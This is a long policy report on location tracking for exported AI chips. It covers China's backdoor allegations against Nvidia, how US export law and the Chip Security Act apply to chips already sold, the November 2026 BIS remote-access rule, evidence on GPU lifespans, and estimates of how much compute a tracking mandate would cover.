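Foreign governments could discourage or forbid the update. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, about two weeks after the Trump administration had allowed sales of the chip to resume. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. It also pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking. The regulator invoked China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, according to its statement quoted by TRT World. Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) warned that a confirmed backdoor would badly damage Nvidia's global business.

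Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them." It thereby denied the charge that it could disable chips remotely, but didn't say whether it could locate them. In a longer statement, Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 that gave the authorities a way to read protected messages and turned out to have serious security flaws. Nvidia did accept optional software features that the user controls, such as those for finding a lost phone.

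Supporters of location checks say that this exception covers what they want. The CAIS Action Fund notes that the Chip Security Act explicitly does not require kill switches or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's functions. A delay-based check can't read a customer's data or detect which model a chip is training. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts who spoke to Reuters agreed that Nvidia could verify location without weakening a chip's security.

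The comparison with the Clipper Chip is therefore weak, but the dispute over control is harder to settle. If owners can switch the check off, it stays within what Nvidia defended in 2025, but smugglers can switch it off too. If owners must run it to get more chips, it is not really optional. Nvidia moved toward compulsion in November 2026, which Bloomberg called a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

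Privacy also worries foreign buyers. The CAIS Action Fund says that under the bill, location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Fleet Intelligence's records, by contrast, are used in BIS audits. Hoefer adds that a chip-tracking system would itself attract attackers and could expose the locations of sensitive sites.

Industry groups fear that customers who distrust tracked chips will buy elsewhere. Transformer names Huawei as a possible beneficiary, though Huawei's chips were well behind Nvidia's in quality and scale. The CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking would help exports, because without it the United States must either restrict sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. Buyers in those regions may partly agree. Richard Rudometkin, the server company executive willing to install Fleet Intelligence, told Martin that he supported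 extra safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region."

Chinese opposition would also make a missing response weaker evidence of smuggling. If Beijing told companies not to install the update, the 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold legally in China would not respond, and neither would the smuggled chips. Even with a 95% response rate everywhere else, only about one in five unresponsive Nvidia chips would be smuggled. A regulator could exclude the H20s because Nvidia made that model for China. It could exclude H200s exported under license only if the sellers had recorded the chips' serial numbers.

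## Does the law reach chips that have already been sold?

US export law can apply to a chip again when someone moves it to another country, transfers it to a new user abroad or puts it to a new use there. If the chip stays in place with the same owner and the same use, the law usually imposes no new requirements. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require checks on exported chips, would leave this gap open. A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closes a small part of it, for foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

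### How export law follows a chip

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, apply to the item and not just to its first sale. A chip of US origin remains subject to them wherever it goes. So do many chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software, which is how the rules cover an Nvidia chip from Taiwan. Three kinds of event can require a license:

- An **export** sends the chip from the United States to another country.
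- A **reexport** sends it from one foreign country to another.
- An **in-country transfer** changes the chip's user, or what the user does with it, within one foreign country.

None of these has to involve a sale. A company that ships its own server from Malaysia to China has reexported it.

Each new sale or shipment of a chip is subject to the rules in force on the day it happens. In 2024 a Malaysian company could generally buy H100s without a US license, though it would have needed one to send them on to Shanghai. Since November 19, 2026 it has also generally needed a license to sell those same H100s to another Malaysian company, although its original purchase is still lawful. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the new licensing requirement covers transfers within Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore,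 Thailand and Brazil as well as shipments to them. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the seller files reports.

Export rules still apply to smuggled chips after they arrive. One provision, General Prohibition Ten, forbids anyone to buy, store, use or service an item if they know that someone broke the rules in supplying it. BIS can therefore act against the holder of a smuggled H100 under existing law, if it can find the chip and show that the holder knew of the violation.

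A license can also impose duties that continue after delivery. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the buyer to screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. BIS could similarly require a location check in future licenses. Chips that needed no license have no such conditions, and BIS can't add them afterwards.

### What export law leaves out

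If a Japanese university bought H100s in 2023, still uses them for its own research, and has not exported, reexported or transferred them since, BIS has nothing to license. The university doesn't have to report where the chips are or install an update. Companies generally have to keep export records for only five years, so sellers of the first A100s, which Nvidia released in 2020, may already have thrown theirs away.

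The rules restrict resale less when chips are inside the United States. They define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, so a company in Texas can sell used H100s to a company in Ohio without BIS's permission. The seller could still be liable if it knew the buyer planned to smuggle them out.

### What the Chip Security Act would cover

Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill with Bill Foster in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill. The original text, *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on each covered chip "before it is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". A July 2025 revision, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, 2025), extended the deadline to one year and changed "outfitted with" to "be secured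 by", which better fits an audit or a software update.

Later versions of the bill omit the word "before". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which applies to any covered product that "is exported, reexported, or in-country transferred" to a foreign country or within one. The text that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June has nearly the same wording.

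A court would probably not count a chip exported in 2024 as a product "that is exported". In *Carr v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a criminal law about sex offenders who travel between states and then fail to register, which used the present tense "travels", did not cover journeys made before the law existed. Courts also presume that a statute does not apply to past events unless Congress clearly states that it does, and this bill contains no such statement.

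The bill would therefore treat an old H100 differently depending on where it is and what happens to it:

- **Someone resells it abroad.** Once Commerce's requirement is in force, the chip would need a security mechanism, whether the buyer is in the same country or another one.
- **It stays abroad with the same owner and use.** The requirement would not apply, however long the chip keeps running.
- **It is in the United States.** The requirement would not apply, even if the chip changed hands, until someone exported it.

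An old chip would not necessarily need new firmware to be resold. The March text allows "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", including "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Commerce would choose among the options, which Newsroom America describes as facility inspections, company attestations (statements by the company, not cryptographic proofs from the chip) and ping-based location signals. An Ampere server that couldn't prove its identity remotely could still be sold abroad if Commerce accepted inspections.

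Inspections would be weaker evidence, however. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could move any chips it wanted to hide before the auditors came. The objection is reasonable, but Commerce could require short-notice visits without any change to the bill.

The required mechanism would also do less than tracking as defined in this report. It would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", and it might be able to do that by ruling out China without establishing where the chip is. The bill's 2026 version also exempts chips exported for uses other than AI, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

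Another provision might reach further back. An August 2025 version of the bill posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) included a notification duty for anyone who "has received a license, or other authorization" to export covered chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. The phrase "has received" could include licenses issued before the bill passed. If the final text keeps it, an exporter that learned in 2028 that a chip it had shipped under license in 2025 had been diverted might have to tell BIS, though it would not have to look for such evidence.

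### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in mid-November 2026. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On November 13, Newsroom America reported that the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills under consideration for the Senate's version. On November 18, Rehman wrote that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was expected in December.

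If the bill became law in December 2026 with the one-year deadline, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. Chips exported in the meantime would add to the number of untracked chips unless Commerce acted sooner, which the bill would allow.

### The November 2026 rule on data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was barred from buying. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover supplying cloud computing capacity. BIS confirmed that position in 2014.

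The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect before the public had commented on it, adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. An exporter, reseller or data center now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. Those companies have their headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the license requirement by not asking.

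A volume is significant above 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The threshold in H100s is therefore:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

That is about 95 standard eight-chip servers, or about 300 B200s, since each B200 has about 2.5 times the capacity of an H100. Meta used about 21 times as much computing power to train Llama 3, a leading model from 2024, so the threshold is low by comparison.

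The total counts computing power at a single data center or across "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. It seems a Chinese company could stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centers. Those chips would be much less useful for one large training run than 7,000 in the same building, but they could still run trained models for many customers. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how linked sites are counted.

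The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes after delivery. Suppose a data center in Indonesia bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 to serve local customers and now wants to rent all of them to a Chinese company. It would need a license, even though the chips would stay in the same racks. BIS places this duty on the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer, and Morrison Foerster notes that it applies even to a holder who had no part in the original sale. Putting the chips into foreign-built servers does not remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of US content does not apply.

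BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online stores or posts for social media, because it considers them less of a threat to national security.

### Data centers that already serve Chinese companies

Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days from November 19, 2026 (until February 17, 2027) to obtain a license to continue, or they will "face future export restrictions". This part of the rule goes further than the usual trigger in export law because it applies even if the chips' location, owner and use have not changed.

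The stated penalty applies to chips the data center has not yet bought, so an operator that plans to expand has a strong reason to apply for a license, while one that already has all the chips it needs has much less to lose by not applying. The rule also regulates whom the data center serves and does not set up a location check. BIS would learn about a site and its customers from a license application, but a data center with no large Chinese customers could leave its chips untracked.

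Morrison Foerster describes a conditional savings clause for shipments that were already in transit when the rule took effect. It lasts 30 days and would end on December 19, 2026. Clauses like this let qualifying shipments finish their journey under the old rules, but they do not help owners whose chips arrived years ago.

The most contentious part of the rule concerns earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of these projects "significant but contestable." BIS describes the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones, and says that exporting or transferring advanced chips "for" companies based in China already required a license. Some older projects may have needed licenses from the beginning if "for" includes a data center that someone else owns but built mainly for a Chinese customer,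 but not if it covers only chips that the Chinese company itself receives.

A similar argument arose over purchases earlier in 2026. On May 31, BIS confirmed that selling advanced chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company requires a license, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licenses during an 18-month gap, and that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed. If it did, those sales were probably legal and the chips are ordinary old stock. Otherwise, the sellers may have broken the law, and anyone who services the chips knowing this may be breaking it too.

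### Arguments about retroactive duties

Congress could go further than either measure and require owners to register or update the chips they already have. It would first have to answer the complaint that owners had no warning. The Wiley alert provides good evidence for that complaint in the case of remote access, since data centers could rely on two BIS opinions when they signed up Chinese customers. Punishing them now for what they did in 2024 would be hard to defend. A duty to install an update by a future date is different, because an owner would break the law only by missing the deadline. Owners should therefore get time to comply, but the lack of warning is a poor reason to exempt their chips permanently.

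Owners might also object that they paid for a chip with no such conditions attached. American courts have allowed fairly severe limits on lawfully acquired property. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, including those that traders had obtained before the birds were protected. The traders could still keep, display or give away the feathers, so the Court did not treat the ban as a seizure that required compensation. A rule that let owners keep using their chips but required a location check before resale would be milder than the feather ban. If the government confiscated chips, it would normally have to pay for them, because the Court ruled in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a farmer's raisins, that the duty to compensate covers personal property.

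The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the required mechanisms could weaken security and that location verification would be unreliable at scale. These objections apply to the bill in general, but they would matter more if owners had to retrofit chips they already have. A new buyer can decide whether to accept a chip with a location check, while an existing owner would have to add one to a machine that customers already depend on. Congress could reduce the problem by letting owners choose an inspection instead.

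Foreign owners are harder to deal with, mostly because the rules are harder to enforce abroad. BIS can declare that its rules apply to a server in Jakarta, but it can't send inspectors into the building without permission. The November rule relies on outside pressure. BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion and companies that take part in it could face import restrictions, new licensing requirements, a worse status under US export rules or trade blacklisting.

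Such pressure may also make American technology less attractive. CSIS asks whether the Chip Security Act's tracking measures would "preserve global trust in U.S. technology—or erode it". Duties on existing chips would add to that concern, because they would show buyers that Washington can change the terms after they have paid. The November rule has already changed the terms for Malaysian companies that expected to resell their servers at home.

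The case for covering old chips is that what they can do doesn't depend on when they were sold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the computing power it is restricting could train and run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new term for AI, presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing limits by renting chips in third countries. FDD Action makes a similar argument about smuggled chips, which it says power Chinese companies' AI models.

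This argument is stronger for some old chips than for others. An H100 in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents, or that a reseller could send to Shenzhen, is close to the danger that BIS describes. A duty to update an H100 in Microsoft's own data center in Iowa, which is not close to that danger, would need another justification, such as making it easier to investigate the chips that fail to respond.

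## How long do shipped chips stay in use?

AI chips probably stay usable for at least six or seven years, and some for much longer. One supercomputer center replaced fewer than 1% of its A100s and H100s a year. A100s, which Nvidia first sold in 2020, still rent for more than three times what they cost to run. The three-year lifespan that some investors cite mostly refers to how long a chip earns enough to justify its price, which has little effect on how many chips exist.

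A chip's service can end in four ways. It can fail beyond repair, its owner can retire it because newer chips do the same work more cheaply, its owner can resell it, or a recycler can scrap it. Only failure and scrapping reduce the stock. A retired chip in a warehouse still works, and a resold chip may be harder to find than before.

### Failures and replacements

The most direct evidence on permanent failures comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, a total of 11.7 million chip-hours, or about 1,340 chip-years. The operators replaced six chips in that time, or about 0.45% a year.

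Other published rates are much higher:

| Chips | Period | Events counted | Events per 100 chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 A100s in Delta | 895 days | 4 replacements | 0.36 |
| 608 H100s in Delta | 146 days | 2 replacements | 0.82 |
| 16,384 H100s training Llama 3 | 54 days | 268 GPU-related failures, many of them temporary | 11 |
| 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 6 years | Failures, not necessarily permanent | 34 |

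The estimates differ mainly because the studies count different events. A fault in one chip can stop a large training run even if that chip works again after a restart. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Meta attributed 148 of its unplanned stoppages to faulty GPUs and 72 to their memory. Those 220 stoppages equal about nine per 100 chips a year, which people often quote as a 9% failure rate, although Meta was counting interrupted jobs rather than discarded chips.

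Chips can log many errors without needing to be replaced. In the Delta logs, the A100s recorded 8,863 memory-management errors, 1,922 errors on the links between chips, and 34 memory errors that the chips couldn't correct automatically, but the operators replaced only four A100s. Recent Nvidia chips can swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one. According to Cui and colleagues, this and similar features handled 92% of the uncorrectable memory errors on the H100s. The operators replace a chip if the repair repeatedly fails.

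The failure rate measured on Delta is probably lower than the rate in a busy commercial data center. Delta's A100s were in use 51% of the time on average and its H100s 41%, while chips in a large training run work almost constantly. Most of the worst memory faults appeared while the operators were still testing the machine, so they had probably replaced some bad chips before the study period began. The measured rate is also uncertain because it is based on only six replacements. Two of those were H100s, so the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%.

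Titan is a poor guide for the opposite reason. Its GPUs came from a generation that Nvidia introduced in 2012, without the newer memory repairs. The Titan data still influence current estimates. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), for example, uses them to justify a three-year hardware life. A later Oak Ridge machine did much better on one measure, double-bit memory errors, which automatic correction can't fix. Zeoli reports that it ran 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100, at over 80% utilization for five and a half years, and that only 0.4% of them ever had such an error.

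Epoch AI used the Titan and Llama 3 figures to estimate losses across all of Nvidia's data center chips. In early 2025 it estimated that 7% of the total installed computing power had been lost to failures, or 27% on pessimistic assumptions. The Titan data imply one failure per chip every 2.9 years and the Llama 3 data one every 9 years, so Epoch AI chose a mean life between the two, five years. The 27% figure is consistent with the three-year mean life it also tested.

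Both percentages probably overestimate the share of dead chips. Epoch AI treats 2.9 and 9 years as lower bounds on a chip's life, because many of the failures were temporary. If Delta's replacement rate applied everywhere, the loss would have been below 1%, since the average installed chip was less than two years old. That rate can't be extended indefinitely, though, because the study followed its A100s for under two and a half years, and chips may start to fail faster as they age.

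### When a working chip is worth switching off

An owner has a reason to keep a chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to power and house. Zeoli puts that cost at about $0.40 an hour for an A100. On November 3, 2026, A100s rented for an average of $1.49 an hour on Akash Network's marketplace, and H100s for $2.73. At the A100 price, a chip rented out 70% of the time would earn its owner about $6,700 a year after those costs.

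Rents for AI chips have sometimes risen as the chips aged. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour in mid-2023. By October 2025, a one-year contract cost only $1.70 an hour, but the price rose to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* links the increase to a surge in demand for Anthropic's models and for open models. IntuitionLabs found that list prices kept rising in the autumn, with the cloud company Runpod raising its H100 rate from $3.29 to $3.99 between August and October.

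Customers also still rent much older chips. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) gives a median listed price of $1.06 an hour in November 2026 for chips released before 2020, down from $1.77 two years earlier. The median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 over the same period. These price changes partly reflect changes in which chips and providers are listed, so the price levels are more informative than the trends.

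A data center that is short of power can have reason to replace chips that still cover their costs. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and a B200 up to 1,000, but the B200 has about eight times the computing capacity. Replacing A100s with B200s could therefore roughly triple a data center's computing capacity without using more power. The removed A100s would still work, and an operator with spare power might want them.

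The dates when cloud companies retired old chips give a rough idea of how long first owners keep them. According to Zeoli, Google and Microsoft dropped Nvidia's K80 after about seven years. Microsoft retired the V100 in September 2025 at eight years, and Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026 at nine. These ages are counted from each model's launch, so chips bought later were younger. Nvidia's main programming software stopped supporting the V100's generation in August 2025. Zeoli says none of these chips were withdrawn because they had stopped working.

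Google keeps its own chips for a similar time. According to Zeoli, its infrastructure chief said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization. Public research centers may keep chips even longer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that GPUs at Jean Zay, a French supercomputer with 1,456 H100s, do intensive work for five or six years and lighter work for several more, so the study assumes a total life of ten years.

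### Three years or six?

Public debate about chip lifetimes is mainly about company profits. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, a practice called depreciation. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to expenses over four years but $5,000 a year over eight, so assuming a longer life raises reported profit in the early years.

The largest cloud companies lengthened their assumptions about how long servers last as they bought more AI hardware. According to theCUBE Research, Amazon raised its assumption in stages from three years in 2017 to six in 2024, and Google and Microsoft raised theirs from four years to six in 2023. These figures apply to servers in general, not just those with AI chips.

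Amazon and Meta then changed their server depreciation schedules in opposite directions. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers to five years, starting in 2025, and retired others early. In a filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, it reported a charge of about $920 million for those decisions in the last quarter of 2024 and cited the faster pace of technology development, particularly in AI. Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which reduced its depreciation by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Hudson Labs. The big cloud companies still used schedules of roughly five or six years in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

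Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, thinks the chips are really replaced every two to three years. He estimates that by spreading the chips' cost over longer periods, the big cloud companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. In a similar argument reported by Fortune, a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the yearly share of its purchase price and the cost of the money invested in it.

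Some press reports go further and claim that the hardware itself wears out. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, puts a GPU's lifespan at one to three years, citing constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance. Zeoli traces that figure to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect. The replacement data from Delta and the age of the chips still for rent contradict the figure.

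Those who think chips last longer argue that they move to less demanding work as they age. Analysts writing for SiliconANGLE expect today's training chips to run already-trained models later, and say a life of two to three years is incorrect. According to National Law Review, Nvidia says its customers assume a life of four to six years because that matches how long they actually use the chips.

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that a chip can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment was a bad one. Conversely, a company that replaces its chips quickly hasn't shown that the old ones are worthless. People who call the chips a bad investment and people who expect them to stay in use could therefore both be right. If H100 rents fell to $1 an hour, someone who had paid $40,000 for an H100 and its share of the server might never earn an adequate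 return, but could still make about $0.60 an hour by leaving it on. The purchase price doesn't affect that choice because it has already been spent.

For estimating the size of the stock, the case for a lifespan of six years or more is much stronger. The best evidence for a shorter lifespan is that Amazon, a large owner, retired some equipment ahead of schedule. But those retirements covered servers and networking equipment in general, and someone else may still be able to use the chips in a server that Amazon retires.

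The argument that chips will stay in use for a long time depends on demand. Zeoli calculates that A100 rents have fallen by about 18% a year since 2020. At that rate, they would fall from $1.49 to the $0.40 running cost in about 2033. A glut of new chips could bring that date forward by years.

### How much of the 2023 cohort is left

A simple survival formula turns an assumed lifetime into a number of remaining chips. Following Epoch AI, it treats lifetimes as a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The share of chips still in service at age *t* is:

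*S*(*t*) = 1 − Φ((*t* − *m*) / *s*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Epoch AI sets *s* at 1.5 years. If the mean life is five years, an age of three years is (5 − 3) / 1.5 = 1.33 standard deviations below the mean. About 9% of chips have left service by that age, and 91% remain.

Epoch AI's data imply that Hopper chips with the computing power of about 465,000 H100s had entered service by the end of 2023. More than half entered service in the last quarter, so the average starting date was around September. The table follows these chips under the three mean lifespans that Epoch AI tested.

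| Mean life | Left in September 2026 (age 3) | Left in September 2028 (age 5) | Left in September 2030 (age 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: 3 years | 50% (about 230,000) | 9% (42,000) | 0.4% (2,000) |
| Middle: 5 years | 91% (420,000) | 50% (230,000) | 9% (42,000) |
| Long: 9 years | Nearly 100% (465,000) | 99.6% (463,000) | 91% (420,000) |

The short row is hard to reconcile with the market for A100s. It assumes a three-year mean life, which would leave only 2% of the A100s delivered in 2020 in service at age six. Rental listings can't show how many chips have been retired or have failed, because they include only chips still in service. But CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029, which would be odd if nearly all of the early ones had already worn out.

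The middle row is a reasonable guess at how long first owners keep their chips, since it is close to the accounting lives. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the environmental cost of AI video, uses the same average but spreads lifetimes evenly between three and seven years. Under that assumption, every chip is still in service at age three, half are at age five and none are at age seven, so the choice of distribution matters most for the oldest chips.

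The long row is probably closer to the number of chips that still exist and work. Delta's replacement rate alone would leave 97% of the cohort after seven years, and scrapping is unlikely while old chips still rent for several times their running cost. Chips smuggled into China may outlast the rest because their holders have access to repair shops and can't easily buy legal replacements.

### Resale and scrapping

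No public source counts how many AI chips are resold each year, but Epoch AI estimates a rough upper limit from the growth of Nvidia's installed computing power. If that total grows 2.3-fold a year and owners keep chips for three years before selling them, second-hand chips can make up at most about one-twelfth (1 / 2.3³) of it. If owners sold after two years, the limit would be about one-fifth.

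Resale prices are a little better documented. Epoch AI cites anecdotal evidence that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release, which would be around $17,000 for an H100. Rajgopal warns that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. The rise in rental prices during 2026 has probably pushed the value of used H100s above Epoch AI's figure.

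If the large cloud companies keep their Hoppers for five or six years, most of those chips will reach the second-hand market between 2028 and 2031. A tracking rule for new chips could be in effect by then, so buyers who wanted to avoid tracking would have a growing supply of used ones. Resale would also spread the chips out, because a cloud company that can account for 100,000 H100s today might sell them in small lots to hundreds of buyers.

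A resale also makes it harder to hold the original seller responsible. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they knew the reseller intended to divert it.

Even less is known about scrapping. Data centers often shred old storage drives to protect customers' data, but they have less reason to shred AI chips, whose main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Google's old TPUs may be more likely to be scrapped than Nvidia's chips because they have few potential buyers outside Google. Planning for disposal seems to be at an early stage. At an October 2026 industry talk, Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck urged operators to plan, before installing hardware, what will happen to it after they stop using it (Vincent, 2026, *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital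 Problem*).

A regulator can't rely on an owner's word that a chip has been destroyed. An owner could report 1,000 H100s as scrapped and sell them for cash, and the chips would then be in neither the registry nor the data center. A certificate of destruction that lists serial numbers would help, as long as someone other than the owner watched the recycler destroy the chips.

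## What share of AI compute would a tracking mandate cover, and how soon?

If every new AI chip in the world had to be trackable from some cut-off date, tracked chips would provide about 60% of all AI computing capacity after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. These figures assume that capacity keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, its recent rate. The Chip Security Act would apply only to chips sent or transferred abroad, so it would probably never cover more than about a quarter of the total.

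All the coverage figures here are this report's own calculations from published data on growth, location and production, not forecasts by the organizations that supplied the data.

### The coverage formula

Coverage is the share of all AI computing capacity that is tracked at a given date. It depends on five quantities:

- *g* is the factor by which total capacity grows each year.
- *t* is the number of years since the cut-off date.
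- *s* is the share of the old stock (everything supplied before the cut-off) that still works after *t* years.
- *c* is the share of new capacity that the mandate covers.
- *r* is the share of the surviving old stock that owners have retrofitted.

If total capacity on the cut-off date is 1, it is *g*ᵗ after *t* years. The surviving old chips then make up *s* / *g*ᵗ of the total, and new chips make up the rest. Coverage is:

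*c* × (1 − *s* / *g*ᵗ) + *r* × *s* / *g*ᵗ

Coverage is the share of total compute that comes from tracked new chips plus the share that comes from retrofitted old ones. Suppose capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and no old chips fail. After two years, total capacity is 6.25 times its starting level, so old chips provide 16% of it and new chips provide 84%. If the mandate covers 90% of new capacity and owners have retrofitted 30% of old capacity, coverage is 0.9 × 84% + 0.3 × 16%, or about 80%.

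Both *c* and *r* count only chips that someone can verify. If a law applies to every new chip but one in ten never responds to a check, *c* is 0.9.

### How fast coverage rises

The table assumes that all old chips keep working and that nobody retrofits them.

| Growth in capacity per year | Share of new capacity covered | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 100% | 70% | 91% | 97% |
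| 2.5-fold | 100% | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 2-fold | 100% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 3.3-fold | 30% | 21% | 27% | 29% |
| 2.5-fold | 30% | 18% | 25% | 28% |

The first growth rate is Epoch AI's older estimate for the period since 2022, and the second is its October 2026 estimate for the period since 2024. Growth affects how quickly coverage rises, but the mandate's scope limits how high it can go. A mandate that covers 30% of new chips can never cover more than 30% of capacity unless owners retrofit old chips.

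Nvidia's switch to Blackwell shows how quickly new chips can provide more computing capacity than old ones. Within about a year, Blackwells provided 56% of the capacity the company had delivered, close to the 60% the formula gives after one year of 2.5-fold growth.

How long old chips last makes little difference to these percentages. Epoch AI points out that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. If a quarter of the old chips disappeared within three years, coverage at 2.5-fold growth would be 95% instead of 94%.

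Retrofitting existing chips would add much more coverage at the start of a mandate than later. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips provided about 65% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If owners updated all of them but no other existing chips, a mandate on all new chips would cover about 65% of capacity on the first day. After one year, the retrofit would raise coverage from 60% to 86%, but after three years only from 94% to 98%.

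Assuming that a retrofit reaches every Hopper and Blackwell chip gives an upper limit on the retrofit's coverage. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that manufacturers could recall and modify only "some fraction" of existing chips, though the retrofit they consider is more demanding because it would add hardware that lets a chip prove what it has been used for. Under the Chip Security Act, resales abroad would also gradually bring some old chips under tracking.

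### Which new chips a mandate would miss

Chips installed in the United States are the largest group that the Chip Security Act would miss. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in all other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the US share at roughly 75%. Together, these estimates imply that 25% to 28% of capacity is abroad.

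Some of that foreign capacity uses chips designed by Chinese companies, which the bill would not cover. Huawei's chips alone made up about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Subtracting them puts *c* at 22–25%, assuming that a chip doesn't count as exported if it only passes through a foreign factory on its way to an American data center. If *c* is 25% and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, coverage would be 15% after one year, 21% after two and 23% after three.

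The share of new chips going abroad may differ from the share since 2022, partly because it depends on trade policy. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that regulatory uncertainty stalled H200 sales to China in March 2026. Nvidia then moved manufacturing capacity from the H200 to its newer Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered.

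Because the bill regulates exports, its coverage outside the United States is also a fairer measure than its worldwide coverage. The bill would cover about nine-tenths of the new capacity installed outside the United States. If foreign capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year, the bill would cover 54% of all foreign capacity after one year, 76% after two and 84% after three. That would be a large improvement for investigators in places such as Malaysia.

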